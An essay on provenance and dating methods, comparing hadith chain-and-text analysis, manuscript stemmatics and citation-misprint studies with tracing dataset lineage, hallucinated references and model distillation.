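Metadata is information about an item, such as its author, date and method of collection. How much a complete set of metadata proves depends on who supplies it. Let g be the share of genuine items with complete metadata, and f the share of false ones. Complete metadata then multiplies the odds that an item is genuine by

g / f

Suppose that buyers of review datasets do not yet ask for metadata. Perhaps 40% of honest sellers supply it anyway, because they kept good records, but only 5% of dishonest sellers do. Honest sellers are then 8 times as likely to supply it, so a buyer who started at even odds should be 89% confident that a seller who does is honest. Once buyers insist on complete metadata, 80% of honest sellers supply it, since some have lost their records, while all dishonest sellers do, because they have a model fill in every field. Honest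 sellers are now only 0.8 times as likely to supply it, and the buyer's confidence falls to 44%, which makes complete metadata slight evidence against the dataset.

Schacht's rule about perfect chains describes the same reversal, but he pushed it too far when he called a chain that runs from father to son, or from master to freedman, "a positive indication" that the hadith is not authentic. That would be true only if forgers used family chains more often than honest transmitters did, and many people really did learn from their fathers.

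Irregularities can be better evidence, as long as forgers don't think to imitate them. Motzki relied on them in studying Ibn Jurayj, an eighth-century Meccan scholar who cites more than a hundred informants but takes most of his material from two. Ibn Jurayj also gives his own opinions and admits when he is unsure of a text. Motzki argued that a forger would be very unlikely to produce such an uneven record, or to give his own opinion when he could have attributed it to an older authority.

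P. J. Gledhill objected that the material from one of those two informants, ʿAtaʾ ibn Abi Rabah, often looks quite different in another early collection. This makes the pattern less useful as a sign of authenticity, though it doesn't show that Ibn Jurayj invented his material, since different pupils may have recorded different things. Schacht had also warned in *Origins of Muhammadan Jurisprudence* that people added circumstantial details to hadiths to make them seem authentic. A seller who learns that buyers trust untidy data can likewise ask a model for misspelled reviews with a few missing dates.

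## Comparing the chain with the wording

A transmitter could give a hadith a false chain by changing a name or two, but his text would often still resemble the version he had really heard. In the 1990s, Harald Motzki, Gregor Schoeler and Andreas Görke based a dating method on this resemblance. They called it isnad-cum-matn analysis because it compares the chain (isnad) with the text (matn).

### The steps of the method

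The historian first collects every surviving version of a hadith, from law books, histories and biographies as well as hadith collections. For the hadith about Aisha's age when she married Muhammad, Little gathered more than 200 reports.

Next, the historian charts the chains, following each version's chain back from the book that contains it and marking the people at whom chains meet. These include the common link and any of his pupils who taught the hadith to several students.

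The historian then groups the texts by their wording, comparing their episodes, the order of those episodes, and their phrasing. Most differences come from retelling. For example, some versions of a hadith have *nakaha* for "married" where others have *tazawwaja*. The two words look nothing alike in Arabic script, so someone probably paraphrased. Where one version has *jumayma* and another *humayma*, which differ in writing only by a dot, a copyist probably made a mistake.

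The historian checks whether the two groupings agree. If they do, he reconstructs the common link's version from what the pupils' versions share, and treats wording that only one pupil has as that pupil's own change. The reconstruction is usually approximate. It also gives a date, since the hadith must have existed in roughly that form by the time the common link died.

Little illustrates the test with an imaginary case in which a common link teaches a text, A, to three pupils. Each pupil adds something and teaches the result to three students, who make small changes of their own.

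| Pupil | What he teaches | What his students write down |
|---|---|---|
| First | AB | AB1, AB2, AB3 |
| Second | AC | AC4, AC5, AC6 |
| Third | AD | AD7, AD8, AD9 |

A historian with only the nine students' texts can sort them by wording into a B group, a C group and a D group. Sorting them by chain gives the same three groups. A appears in all nine texts, so it probably belonged to the common link's version.

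Motzki argued that real transmission would produce a match like this and systematic forgery probably would not. Nine texts can be divided into three groups of three in 280 ways, so if people had attached chains to texts at random, a perfect match would occur one time in 280. Herbert Berg, another historian of early Islam, adds that mass fabrication should tend to produce random results, yet historians keep finding the match.

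### Loose and exact at the same time

Christopher Melchert, who supervised Little's thesis, noticed that the method needs transmission to be loose at one step and exact at the next. The first pupil has to turn A into AB, but his students have to keep both A and B. If they had changed the text as freely as he did, one might have dropped B and another A, and the groups would have disappeared. It also seems odd that people would memorize the names in a chain exactly while rewording the text.

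Little answers that transmission became more exact over time. Most common links taught in the eighth century, when people usually retold hadiths in their own words. Their pupils taught around 800, when written notes were becoming normal, and later students and copyists changed very little. As separate evidence of this shift, transmitters began at about the same time to reproduce their teachers' exact terms, such as "he told us", where earlier ones had written a vague "from".

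This is a good answer, but if wording was least stable before the common link, the common link's version is a poor guide to anything he heard from someone else. Little calls his own defence a "pyrrhic victory" for anyone hoping to reconstruct an earlier version.

### A match produced by borrowing

Melchert also objected that people could produce the match by borrowing from one another. Little describes a case with four transmitters, and the lame-horse example fits it if we add one more man, Hamid. Yusuf credited his invented saying to the dead Zayd, and Bakr learned it from Yusuf but named only Zayd. Hamid learned it from Yusuf or Bakr and also named only Zayd.

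If each of the three living men rewords the saying a little and teaches it to careful students, the surviving texts will fall into three groups, one for each teacher. The historian will see the same pattern as in the table, with all the chains meeting at Zayd as the common link.

If Hamid learned the saying from Bakr, his text might still contain a phrase that Bakr had added. But the phrase would be missing if Hamid had dropped it, or if he had learned the saying from Yusuf instead.

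Little replies that genuine transmission is the better explanation overall, because the spread of writing independently predicts groups that grow tighter with each generation. That supports the later part of the chains, but gives much less support to the part Melchert questioned. Students who took notes would have preserved the wording of Yusuf, Bakr and Hamid just as well if all three had lied about Zayd. Berg's argument has the same weakness, since borrowing isn't random. To show that the three men heard the saying from Zayd, a historian needs a reason to think they could not easily have copied one another.

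### Little's criticisms of Motzki

Motzki often tried to rule out borrowing by pointing to differences between texts. He reasoned that if Bakr had copied Yusuf, Bakr's text should contain Yusuf's details, so if some are missing, the two men probably drew on a common source. Little accepts this only for the period after about 800, when transmitters tried to preserve what they received. Before then, he argues, a borrower could paraphrase, forget and embellish as freely as a pupil.

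Motzki also never explained how much difference was enough to show that two versions were independent. He wrote that the differences between two versions were "so many and sometimes so substantial" that neither could depend on the other, which assumes what he needed to show. Melchert complained that Motzki took agreement between two transmitters as proof of a common source and disagreement as proof of independence, so it was hard to see what evidence could count against him.

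Little's main example is Motzki's study of a hadith about cats. Abu Qatada, a Companion of Muhammad, lets a cat drink from the water he is using to wash before prayer. When someone is surprised, he cites Muhammad's example. Different versions name different relatives of Abu Qatada, or a student, as the witness. Motzki concluded that several people had remembered the same event and that the story went back to Abu Qatada, who died in 673 or 674.

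But most of these supposedly separate memories follow the same six steps, and nearly all use the same verb to say that Abu Qatada "inclined" the vessel towards the cat. Independent witnesses would be unlikely to agree on that. Two of the versions name Abu Qatada's son ʿAbd Allah as the witness, and each is closer to versions from another transmitter, Ishaq, than to the other. Motzki had asked how two forgers could both have chosen ʿAbd Allah by chance. Little points out that Ishaq named ʿAbd Allah's wife as his source, which made her husband an obvious choice.

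### A stricter version of the method

Little gives up the argument from difference and relies instead on whether groups of texts match particular people. His rules can be stated in terms of the imaginary case.

| What the historian finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The texts credited to the first pupil resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's | He really taught that wording |
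| The texts credited to him resemble other people's more than one another | Several people used his name falsely, or mixed other versions into his |
| A text has the first pupil's wording, but its chain bypasses him | Someone took his text and gave it a new chain |
| A phrase of the first pupil's turns up in just one of the second pupil's texts | Someone mixed the two versions |
| Only one pupil has a certain detail | He added it |

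The last rule is the least certain, because the common link may have mentioned the detail only once. Little thinks an addition is usually more likely, because otherwise several pupils would have had to omit the same detail, and because stories tend to grow as people retell them.

These rules are an improvement because evidence can count against a chain. They still depend on an assumption about how transmission changed, and Little uses the match between chains and wordings as part of his evidence for that change. *The Deconstruction of the Common Link Theory*, an article on Motzki's dispute with Juynboll, argues that the method faces a "structural circularity". The independent evidence for the spread of writing reduces this circularity but doesn't remove it for the decades before writing became common.

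Historians also disagree about how to treat the single lines of transmission that Juynboll rejected. Motzki (2012), in *Methods of Dating Early Legal Traditions*, argues that the text can sometimes corroborate such a chain. Pavel Pavlovitch is more suspicious. He writes that transmitters used single lines to conceal "borrowings from multiple sources" (quoted in a review by Scheiner).

Excluding single lines of transmission greatly affects the dates. Pavlovitch studied seven reports about *kalala*, a Qur'anic term in inheritance law, and dated two of them to the first quarter of the second Islamic century (roughly 719 to 742). Motzki thinks six of the seven belong there if single lines are not excluded from the start.

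### The hadith of Aisha's age

According to most versions of this hadith, Muhammad married Aisha when she was six or seven and consummated the marriage when she was nine. Juynboll and Brown both traced the hadith to Aisha. Little applied his rules to every version he could find and could trace it no further back than the middle of the eighth century.

Most of the texts formed groups that matched particular transmitters. The most prolific was Aisha's great-nephew Hisham ibn ʿUrwa, who taught several versions of different lengths. Hisham first credited the report only to his father, ʿUrwa, but later extended the chain to Aisha, as did many who transmitted it after him. Little found similar extensions in other branches.

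He eliminated many of the chains that reach Aisha because someone had extended them, or had added her age to an older report that did not mention it. Five remained. If she were their common source, they should resemble one another more than they resemble anyone else's reports. The reports traced to Hisham pass this test, but these five do not. Four are more similar to other people's reports, and the fifth, in which her parents fatten her up for the marriage, survives in only one book and shares little with the others.

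Little needed other kinds of evidence to get from several eighth-century transmitters to one inventor. Hisham's short version could have given rise to nearly all the rest. The earliest common links lived in Iraq or had moved there, as Hisham had, and the earliest Medinan collections lack the hadith. Little concludes that Hisham created it in Kufa between 754 and 765. Many people in Kufa were hostile to Aisha because she had opposed ʿAli, whom the Shiʿa revere. Emphasizing her youth drew attention to her virginity at marriage, which set her apart from Muhammad's other wives.

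There is strong evidence that the surviving versions took shape in eighth-century Iraq, but the case that Hisham invented the story is weaker. Little himself says the method can seldom reach past a common link, so it would probably have failed to reach Aisha even if she had told the story. The argument for invention therefore rests on geography, the story's absence from the early books, and motive. Motive is the least reliable of these. Little first thought the hadith came from Medina a few generations earlier, and he could explain that origin with a plausible political motive too.

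Little adds that the reported age could be wrong even if the hadith came from Aisha, because people in her society rarely kept track of birth dates. His conclusion remains disputed, and New Lines' *Why Scholars of Islam Disagree* notes that many Muslims are more likely to accept traditionalist arguments.

### Shoemaker and the first Islamic century

If the method can trace reports only as far back as common links from the eighth century, it can reveal little about Muhammad's own lifetime. Görke, Motzki and Schoeler are more hopeful. They have traced reports about Muhammad's life to Hisham's father, ʿUrwa, who died between 711 and 720 and could have spoken to people who knew Muhammad. The reports come mainly through two of ʿUrwa's students, Hisham and the scholar al-Zuhri.

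The historian Stephen Shoemaker objected that these chains are too few. He accepted that many of the reports go back to al-Zuhri, who died in the 740s, but found the case for tracing them further back to ʿUrwa "generally not convincing". He also argued that the method had revealed nothing new about the historical Muhammad.

Görke, Motzki and Schoeler (2012), in *First-Century Sources for the Life of Muhammad?*, reply that two lines can be enough when the texts are long and their differences show that neither depends on the other. They note that Shoemaker accepts the same two lines for some reports and rejects them for others. They add that hardly any long reports bear ʿUrwa's name, and none describes Muhammad's birth or his night journey to heaven. If later storytellers had used ʿUrwa's name systematically, they would surely have credited him with accounts of such famous events.

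Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. Shoemaker spent nine pages arguing that ʿUrwa did not tell a story in which a man protects Abu Bakr, Muhammad's companion and successor, in Mecca. Görke and colleagues reply that they never attributed the story to ʿUrwa, and had written that it was hard to tell whether he or al-Zuhri introduced it.

The two sides hold fairly similar views on Muhammad's emigration to Medina. Görke and colleagues credit ʿUrwa with at least an outline: the Meccans harassed the Muslims, some fled to Abyssinia, many later left for Medina, and finally Muhammad went there with Abu Bakr. Shoemaker allows that a "slim core of tradition" about the emigration might be ʿUrwa's.

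The small number of reports is good evidence against wholesale forgery in ʿUrwa's name, but much weaker evidence against borrowing between his two students or their pupils, which is the danger when only two lines of transmission survive. The problem is worse if Little is right that Hisham falsely credited at least one famous hadith to his father, ʿUrwa. The outline of the emigration story may well come from ʿUrwa, but the details are much less certain.

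### Computer analysis of chains

Comparing hundreds of chains by hand is slow, and recent projects have automated parts of the work. *Linking Hadith Narrator Identities Across Heterogeneous Arabic Biographical Databases* (2026) describes a network of transmitters drawn from 926 books. The network has 814,093 links and 185,216 nodes, about 90 times as many nodes as the next largest published network of this kind.

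The two nodes with the most incoming links are the phrases "his father", with 7,612 links, and "my father", with 5,550, each of which stands for many different men. A program that searched this network for common links would find "his father" first. This problem directly affects Little's case, because al-Bukhari's version of the Aisha hadith comes "from Hisham, from his father, from Aisha".

Other programs group the texts. *Unsupervised Thematic Clustering Of hadith Texts Using The Apriori Algorithm* (2025) looks for words that tend to occur together and finds themes such as worship and revelation. Isnad-cum-matn analysis needs much finer groups, because all the versions of one hadith normally share a theme. *Hadith computational science in the age of large language models* (2026), a review of the field, finds that most computational work still treats hadith as an isolated collection of texts.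 It calls for a system that links each hadith to its transmitters' biographies, to commentaries and to later legal use.

*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) applies hadith criticism to facts that pass through several AI agents, such as one that extracts a claim from a document and another that summarizes it. Each agent has a reliability grade, and a claim's chain is rated no higher than its worst agent. In a test on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, the system held back every claim whose chain included a rejected agent. Its audits graded three of four agents correctly but missed the agent with the most faults, which appeared too rarely in the audited sample.

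Raja has the system judge a claim's chain and its content separately, which is closer to medieval criticism than to Motzki's method. Several agreeing chains can raise a claim's grade if they are independent, and comparing the claim's wording across chains could help expose any copying.

### Testing a dataset's declared lineage

A dataset's lineage is the sequence of sources and changes that produced it. A buyer can test a declared lineage the way a historian tests a chain, by checking whether it matches the differences between versions.

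Suppose that, of the five companies whose restaurant reviews all trace back to one file, two say they bought their copies from a reseller called North and three say they bought theirs from one called South. North spelled out every price in words, and South cut every review to 100 words. If these claims are true, the first two copies should have spelled-out prices and the other three should have reviews cut to 100 words.

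If one of the three companies that named South sells full-length reviews with spelled-out prices, it almost certainly got them from North instead. If its reviews are shortened and also have spelled-out prices, it may have combined the two versions, or one reseller may have bought from the other. The buyer should give little weight to changes that any company might make independently, such as deleting duplicate reviews.

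This test fails if everyone copies the file exactly. In Little's imaginary case, all nine students would then have the text A, and any teacher could appear in their chains without contradicting it. Five identical files of 10,000 reviews would still show a common source, because different people wouldn't independently write the same 10,000 reviews, but the files would fit any account of who bought from whom. Oral transmission rarely has this problem, since people seldom repeat a story word for word.

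Paraphrase restores some of the variation. Suppose North has a language model reword every review, so that "the waiter ignored us" becomes "our server paid us no attention". If a company buys North's reviews and has them reworded again, some may still contain "paid us no attention". These leftover phrases correspond to the B in AB1.

Repeated rewording eventually destroys inherited phrases. Suppose North's model puts one distinctive phrase in each of the 10,000 reviews, and each later rewrite removes half of those that remain. After three rewrites, about 1,250 reviews still have North's phrase. If a model working from the original file would choose the same phrase 1% of the time, an unrelated version would have only about 100, so the difference is obvious. After ten rewrites, only about ten inherited phrases are left, too few to stand out from the 100 or so coincidences. The method therefore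 works best when each company changes the text enough to add distinctive phrases but not enough to erase earlier ones, the balance Melchert found puzzling in hadith.

The coincidences are a bigger problem if two companies use the same model, because it may tend to produce the same phrases each time. A buyer who has the original file and the model can measure this by having the model reword the file several times and counting how often the phrases recur. Historians can't run an equivalent test, because an eighth-century teacher can't retell his story to new pupils.

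Datasets also make one kind of forgery easier. Berg's argument that fabrication favours randomness assumes that many forgers work separately. A single seller could have a model write nine versions of a dataset in three distinct families, then attach a lineage that matches them perfectly. A match is much stronger evidence that the lineage is real if the buyer obtains the versions from competing companies than if one seller supplies them all.

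## Copied errors as evidence of descent

The phrase "paid us no attention" helps a buyer trace restaurant reviews because North's model introduced it. Phrases from the original file don't help, because any copy may contain them, whoever supplied it. Editors of old manuscripts use the same principle. Two copies that share an error probably descend from an earlier copy that already had it. A shared correct reading is weaker evidence, because each copy may have preserved it from the original. The method, named after the nineteenth-century German scholar Karl Lachmann, produces a stemma, or family tree of copies.

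### A stemma of three copies

Suppose a lost farming manual read "Sow six sacks of barley in March, and harrow the field twice before rain". Three copies survive.

| Copy | Text |
|---|---|
| A | Sow sixty sacks of barley in March, and harrow the fold before rain |
| B | Sow sixty sacks of barley in March, and harrow the field before grain |
| C | Sow six sacks of barley in May, and harrow the field twice before rain |

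All three have "barley", which shows only that they are copies of the same manual. But A and B both have "sixty" and both lack "twice", so they probably share a source that C's scribe did not use. Neither seems to be that source, because A has "fold" and B has "grain", and the other copy has neither mistake. The editor therefore assumes a lost copy, X, that contained the two shared errors:

- original → X → A
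- original → X → B
- original → C

Two of the three copies have "sixty", but both got it from X, so the editor counts them as one witness against C. The editor then has to choose the reading that makes more sense, and sixty sacks is too much seed for one field.

The method depends on correctly judging that "sixty" is an error. If the manual had really said "sixty", A and B would share a correct reading, which would be no evidence that X existed. Errors in citations are easier to identify, because anyone can look up the real page number.

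### Two weaknesses of the rule

Two scribes can make the same mistake independently. A short word like "twice" is easy to skip, so editors give more weight to unusual errors and to several errors shared by the same copies. If two scribes had a 1 in 20 chance of both dropping "twice" and a 1 in 50 chance of both writing "sixty", and the two slips were unrelated, the chance that they would share both errors would be 1 in 1,000.

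Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* describes a case in which two sociologists, Cole and Cole, made three mistakes in quoting a passage from a book by Ortega. Hoerman and Nowicke later found seven papers that cited Cole and Cole and quoted the same passage. Six of them repeated all three mistakes, so their quotations almost certainly did not come from Ortega's book.

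The other weakness is that a scribe may use more than one source, which editors call contamination. If a fourth copy had both "sixty" and "May", its scribe may have worked from both X and C. A tree that gives each copy one parent can't represent this. Scribes also correct mistakes they notice. Someone copying A could have changed "fold" back to "field", so B might descend from A after all.

### Misprints in citations

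Misprinted page numbers suit the method well, because they are arbitrary and few people notice them. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury studied citations of a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. The paper had about 4,300 citations, and 196 of them gave a wrong volume, page or year. Those 196 contained only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

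The simplest estimate assumes that the first person to make each misprint had consulted the original, and that everyone who repeated it had copied someone else's reference. Let D be the number of distinct misprints, T the total number, and R the share of citing authors who took the reference from the original. Then

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

The first assumption is doubtful, because people also make mistakes while copying. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) reaches the same figure without that assumption. The 45 misprints account for 151 repeats, or about 3.4 copies each. People who copy a reference don't know whether it is correct, so they should copy correct references as often as misprinted ones. That gives about 3.4 copied references for every one taken from the original, so R is 1/(1 + 3.4), or 0.23 again.

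Their full model also allows for misprints that people make while copying. Each new author finds the paper in an earlier reference list, then takes the details from the original with probability R and from the list otherwise. Either way, the author makes a new misprint with probability M. A new citation is therefore wrong if its author makes a fresh mistake or faithfully copies an old one. If N is the number of citations and the share of misprints has settled down,

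T/N = M + (1 − R)(1 − M) · T/N

M is about D/N, since each citation adds a new distinct misprint with probability M. Solving for R gives

R = (D/T) · (N − T) / (N − D) ≈ 0.22

The estimate falls to 0.17 if the model starts with a correct first citation and lets misprints accumulate over time.

Estimates for twelve well-known physics papers ranged from about 10% to 58%. The pooled estimate was 18%, and Simkin and Roychowdhury conclude that authors copy 70% to 90% of scientific citations from other reference lists. The estimate for any one paper can depend heavily on a single misprint. Without its most common misprint, the 1973 paper would have 44 distinct misprints out of 118, and the simple estimate would rise from 23% to 37%.

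### Objections to the misprint study

Simkin and Roychowdhury dispute some critics' suggestion that people could repeat a misprint by chance because some slips are much likelier than others. They say a typical reference has more than 50 likely misprints. If one of them had a 1 in 50 chance of being the misprint in any wrong citation, it should appear about four times in 196 wrong citations, but the most common misprint appeared 78 times. Chance would explain that only if about 40% of all slips independently produced the same wrong number.

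Authors can also repeat their own mistakes in later papers. When Simkin and Roychowdhury removed 39 repeats from papers with an author in common, the simple estimate rose to 29%.

Eugene Garfield, who founded the Science Citation Index, had a more basic objection to using such a database. In a mailing-list discussion, *A mathematical theory of citing*, Garfield (2007) explained that the index groups variants of a reference under one heading. If that heading contains a misprint, everyone listed under it seems to have made the misprint. Only the original articles can show what each author wrote.

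Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the misprints in this way. They found 72 in the articles themselves, but in the other 16 cases the article gave the right volume, page and year. If the same proportion held for all 196 misprints, about 160 would be real. Even if none of the 45 distinct misprints came from the database, the simple estimate would rise only to 28%.

Garfield's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a scientist may copy a reference to a paper he read years ago because copying is quicker than finding the paper again. Simkin and Roychowdhury think the most natural assumption is that people who copied a reference had not read the paper, but they admit that they can't prove it. A repeated misprint is good evidence of where the author got the reference, but much weaker evidence that he hadn't read the paper. Muir (2002) overstated the evidence in *Scientists exposed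 as sloppy reporters* by reporting that most scientists "do not bother to read the original".

In the same discussion, the statistician Quentin Burrell said that the original study contained elementary arithmetic mistakes and that copying was not the only possible explanation, though he accepted that the later model was consistent with the data. But no other explanation easily accounts for 78 identical misprints, so copying was probably common even if the exact rate is uncertain.

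### False references that gain citations

A reference to a nonexistent work can spread in the same way, which raises the same question of who copied from whom. The best-known example is "The art of writing a scientific article", supposedly published in 2000 by J. Van der Geer and two co-authors. The publisher Elsevier invented it to show authors how to format a reference. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) found 398 citations of it in Web of Science, a large citation database.

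Nearly 90% of the citations were in conference papers, often from a series that Elsevier publishes. Harzing found a conference template that included the example, and realized that authors had typed their papers into the template and forgotten to delete it, rather than copying from one another as in Simkin and Roychowdhury's model. Some had also left in the sample references for a book and a book chapter. These additional shared errors are evidence that the template was the source, because someone who copied the reference from another paper would have had no reason to take all three.

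The stemma is therefore mostly a star, with the template in the middle and hundreds of papers around it. Elsevier later changed the year in the example to 2010, so the year in a paper's reference can suggest which version of the template the paper used.

The template doesn't explain every citation of the phantom reference. In *The phantom reference strikes again*, Harzing (2019) could open 11 of the 19 journal articles that had cited it since the start of 2018. Eight of those 11 cited it to support a specific statement, always on an unrelated subject. Harzing suspects that numbered references hid the mistake and that a software fault may have contributed. By then, the phantom had more than 500 citations in Web of Science.

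In a similar case, a style guide from the University of Victoria in Canada warns readers that many of its sample citations are fictitious. *Education report calling for ethical AI use contains over 15 fake sources* describes how a Canadian education report cited one of these samples as a real source. The match makes the guide the likely origin, but it can't show whether a person copied the sample or a chatbot had learned it in training.

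### A paper that Ben Williamson never wrote

Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, edits a journal. In December 2025 he received a manuscript that cited a paper of his called "Education governance and datafication". Williamson (2026), in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, explains that he never wrote it. When he searched for the title, he found another version:

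| | Version in the manuscript | Version found online |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Williamson | Williamson and Piattoeva |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | *European Educational Research Journal* | *Education and Information Technologies* |
| Volume and pages | 20(3), 279–296 | 27, 3515–3531 |

Williamson writes about these subjects and has published with Nelli Piattoeva, so the reference is believable. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes what appears to be the same phantom reference, which had 43 citations in Google Scholar.

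It seems more likely that language models produced the title several times, with different details each time, than that copying alone led to the two versions. Someone who copies a reference normally takes the journal and page numbers along with the title. Spennemann (2026), in *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, examined 137 papers connected with the phantom and found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases. The rest mostly recombined real authors, journals and keywords. Authors probably copied some of the duplicates from one another, though two people who asked the same model could also have received the same answer.

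### Works known only from reference lists

Google Scholar creates entries for works that it has found only in other papers' reference lists. Someone who searches for a nonexistent work can then find an entry with dozens of citations and, as Information Matters warns, take the entry as confirmation that the work is real.

Databases were creating entries for nonexistent papers long before chatbots. Simkin and Roychowdhury analysed what they thought were 24,295 physics papers, and later discovered that 5,735 of them were misprinted references. These nonexistent papers had an average of three citations each.

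*LLM hallucinations in the wild* suggests that the problem is growing. Zhao and colleagues measured how often references in their four archives matched no real publication but already appeared in Google Scholar because other papers cited them. The rate has risen steeply in all four archives since 2024. The researchers worry that authors and automated tools will copy these references from earlier papers, and that new models will learn them in training.

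These entries also affect the audit by Zhao and colleagues, which accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing a work with that title. A phantom with 43 citations could easily pass that test, so the audit's count of fabricated references probably leaves out some of the most cited ones. Editors shouldn't rely on citation counts either, since all the citations may trace back to one invented reference.

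### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Short phrases can carry errors as well. Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to image tiny objects, but "vegetative electron microscopy" means nothing. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist flagged the phrase in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists comment on published papers. A search in early 2025 found it in nearly two dozen articles.

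Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for research fraud, suggested that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns. "Vegetative" ended a line in the left column, directly across from "electron microscopy" in the right column. A scanning program that read straight across the page would have joined them.

The phrase may also have a second origin. ZME Science reports that it appeared again in papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently through a translation error. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, so the mistake resembles the copyist's error that turned *jumayma* into *humayma*. Most of the articles Magazinov found had authors from Iran, which fits this explanation.

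The same nonsense phrase therefore seems to have arisen twice, once through scanning and once through translation. An editor who assumed that every paper containing it descended from the 1959 article would draw the wrong stemma.

The phrase can now also come from language models. The AI Incident Database reports that GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 could all reproduce it, possibly because they had learned it from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The Conversation's *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (2025) calls it a "digital fossil" that is now almost impossible to remove. A new paper might have got the phrase from a translator, an older paper or a chatbot. Publication dates help a little in telling these sources apart, since the papers from 2017 and 2019 predate GPT-3.

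### Family trees of language models

Researchers have also tried to work out how models are related from the text they produce. In *PhyloLM* (2025), Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri borrow a method from genetics. They give each model the same set of unfinished texts, have it continue each one many times, and record how often each continuation begins in a particular way. If p and q are the frequencies of a given beginning in two models,

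similarity = Σ p·q / √(Σ p² · Σ q²)

where the sums cover every beginning for every text. The distance between the models is −log(similarity).

Suppose the text is "In dry summers, barley roots grow", and one model continues with "deeper" 80% of the time and "slower" 20% of the time. If another model's figures are 60% and 40%, the similarity is 0.94 and the distance about 0.06. Yax and colleagues calculated such distances for 111 open models and 45 closed ones, then used a standard program from biology to build trees from the distances. The trees largely matched the known relationships between the models.

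The method counts every resemblance, including correct answers. Almost any two models will continue "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and an editor tracing the descent of manuscripts would ignore that agreement. The same problem affects a comparison in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, for which Naser (2026) asked ten models for references and measured how much their lists overlapped. For most pairs of models, 15% to 25% of the distinct titles in their two lists appeared in both. For GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, which come from the same company and generation, the figure was 54%. That fits their common origin, but many of the shared titles were real papers that any well-trained model might know.

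A tree also represents distillation poorly, because a student model usually descends from both its teacher and the already trained model that its developer started from. The student resembles a manuscript whose scribe copied from both X and C.

### Shared mistakes and distillation

Mistakes that a student model copies from its teacher may reveal their source. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024, users noticed that it often identified itself as ChatGPT. Nothing would lead a model to make that mistake unless its training data contained text from or about ChatGPT. The next month, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

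The mistake fits at least two histories, however:

- ChatGPT → answers collected to train a model → DeepSeek V3
- ChatGPT → answers that people posted online → web pages collected for training → DeepSeek V3

DeepSeek gave the second explanation in 2025, in material published with a paper in *Nature*. It said the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly. Under both explanations, the error comes from ChatGPT, so it can't show whether DeepSeek collected the answers deliberately.

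A company that suspects distillation may have better evidence in its own records. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic relied on network addresses and other account data, not on shared mistakes. Such records can show who collected a model's answers, but not what they trained on those answers, and outsiders can't inspect the records.

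### When models invent the same reference

Models trained on similar text may also make the same mistakes without any copying. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, random wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to agree more, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

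An invented reference can vary far more than an answer to a multiple-choice question. Naser found that titles that only one of the ten models gave matched a real work 16.5% of the time, compared with 87.4% for titles that two models gave and 95.6% for titles that three or more gave. Naser concludes that separate models are unlikely to invent the same reference, because nothing in their training data leads them to it.

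That is true of most inventions, but "Education governance and datafication" may be an exception. The title combines three of Williamson's usual subjects, so models trained on his work could generate it independently. Naser's figures are consistent with this possibility, since 12.6% of the titles that two models gave had no match. But most of these are probably not shared inventions. Among all the references that Naser's program counted as hallucinated, 58.3% closely resembled real works, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases.

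Two models may invent the same titles because their training was similar, so an investigator can test other models for comparison. Suppose a teacher model invents 200 titles, and a suspected student gives 40 of them when asked the same questions. Models released before the teacher can't have learned from it. If each of them also gives about 40 of those titles, similar training explains the overlap. If each gives only two or three, the student probably learned from the teacher's output, directly or indirectly.

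To find out whether the student's copies of the teacher's invented titles came from the web or from direct distillation, the investigator needs models that are as recent as the student but whose developers are known not to have used the teacher. Any of the invented titles these models produce could have come only from the web. If they also produce about 40 of the titles, the web is a sufficient explanation. If they produce five, direct distillation becomes much more likely. Suitable models are hard to find because few developers disclose enough about their training data.

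The kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. A predictable title such as Williamson's is weak evidence, because models can generate it independently. An invented page range such as 3515–3531 is much stronger, since nothing about education or datafication suggests those numbers. If two papers give the same false title with the same false pages, the references almost certainly have a common source. Neither paper necessarily copied the other, since a chatbot could have given both authors the same answer.

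## Anachronism and style as evidence of date and author

Shared errors help only an investigator who has several copies to compare. But a single text can contain evidence of its own date, because a forger may use a word or mention a fact that didn't exist at the supposed time of writing. Historians call this an anachronism.

### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is a decree in which the Roman emperor Constantine, who died in 337, supposedly gave Pope Sylvester I control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Almost everyone accepted it as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it. In 1440 the Italian scholar Lorenzo Valla attacked it in his *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine*. He worked for King Alfonso of Aragon, who was disputing Italian territory with the pope, but readers didn't have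 to trust Valla to accept his arguments.

Some of Valla's objections to the Donation of Constantine concerned single words. The decree has Constantine consult his "satraps", but satraps were Persian governors, and Valla objected that no Roman decree mentioned them. It describes a diadem of gold and jewels, though a diadem in Constantine's time was a band of cloth. It also places the pope above the patriarch of Constantinople, a city Constantine had not yet built. In the same decree, he announces that he is about to move to Byzantium, the city's future site.

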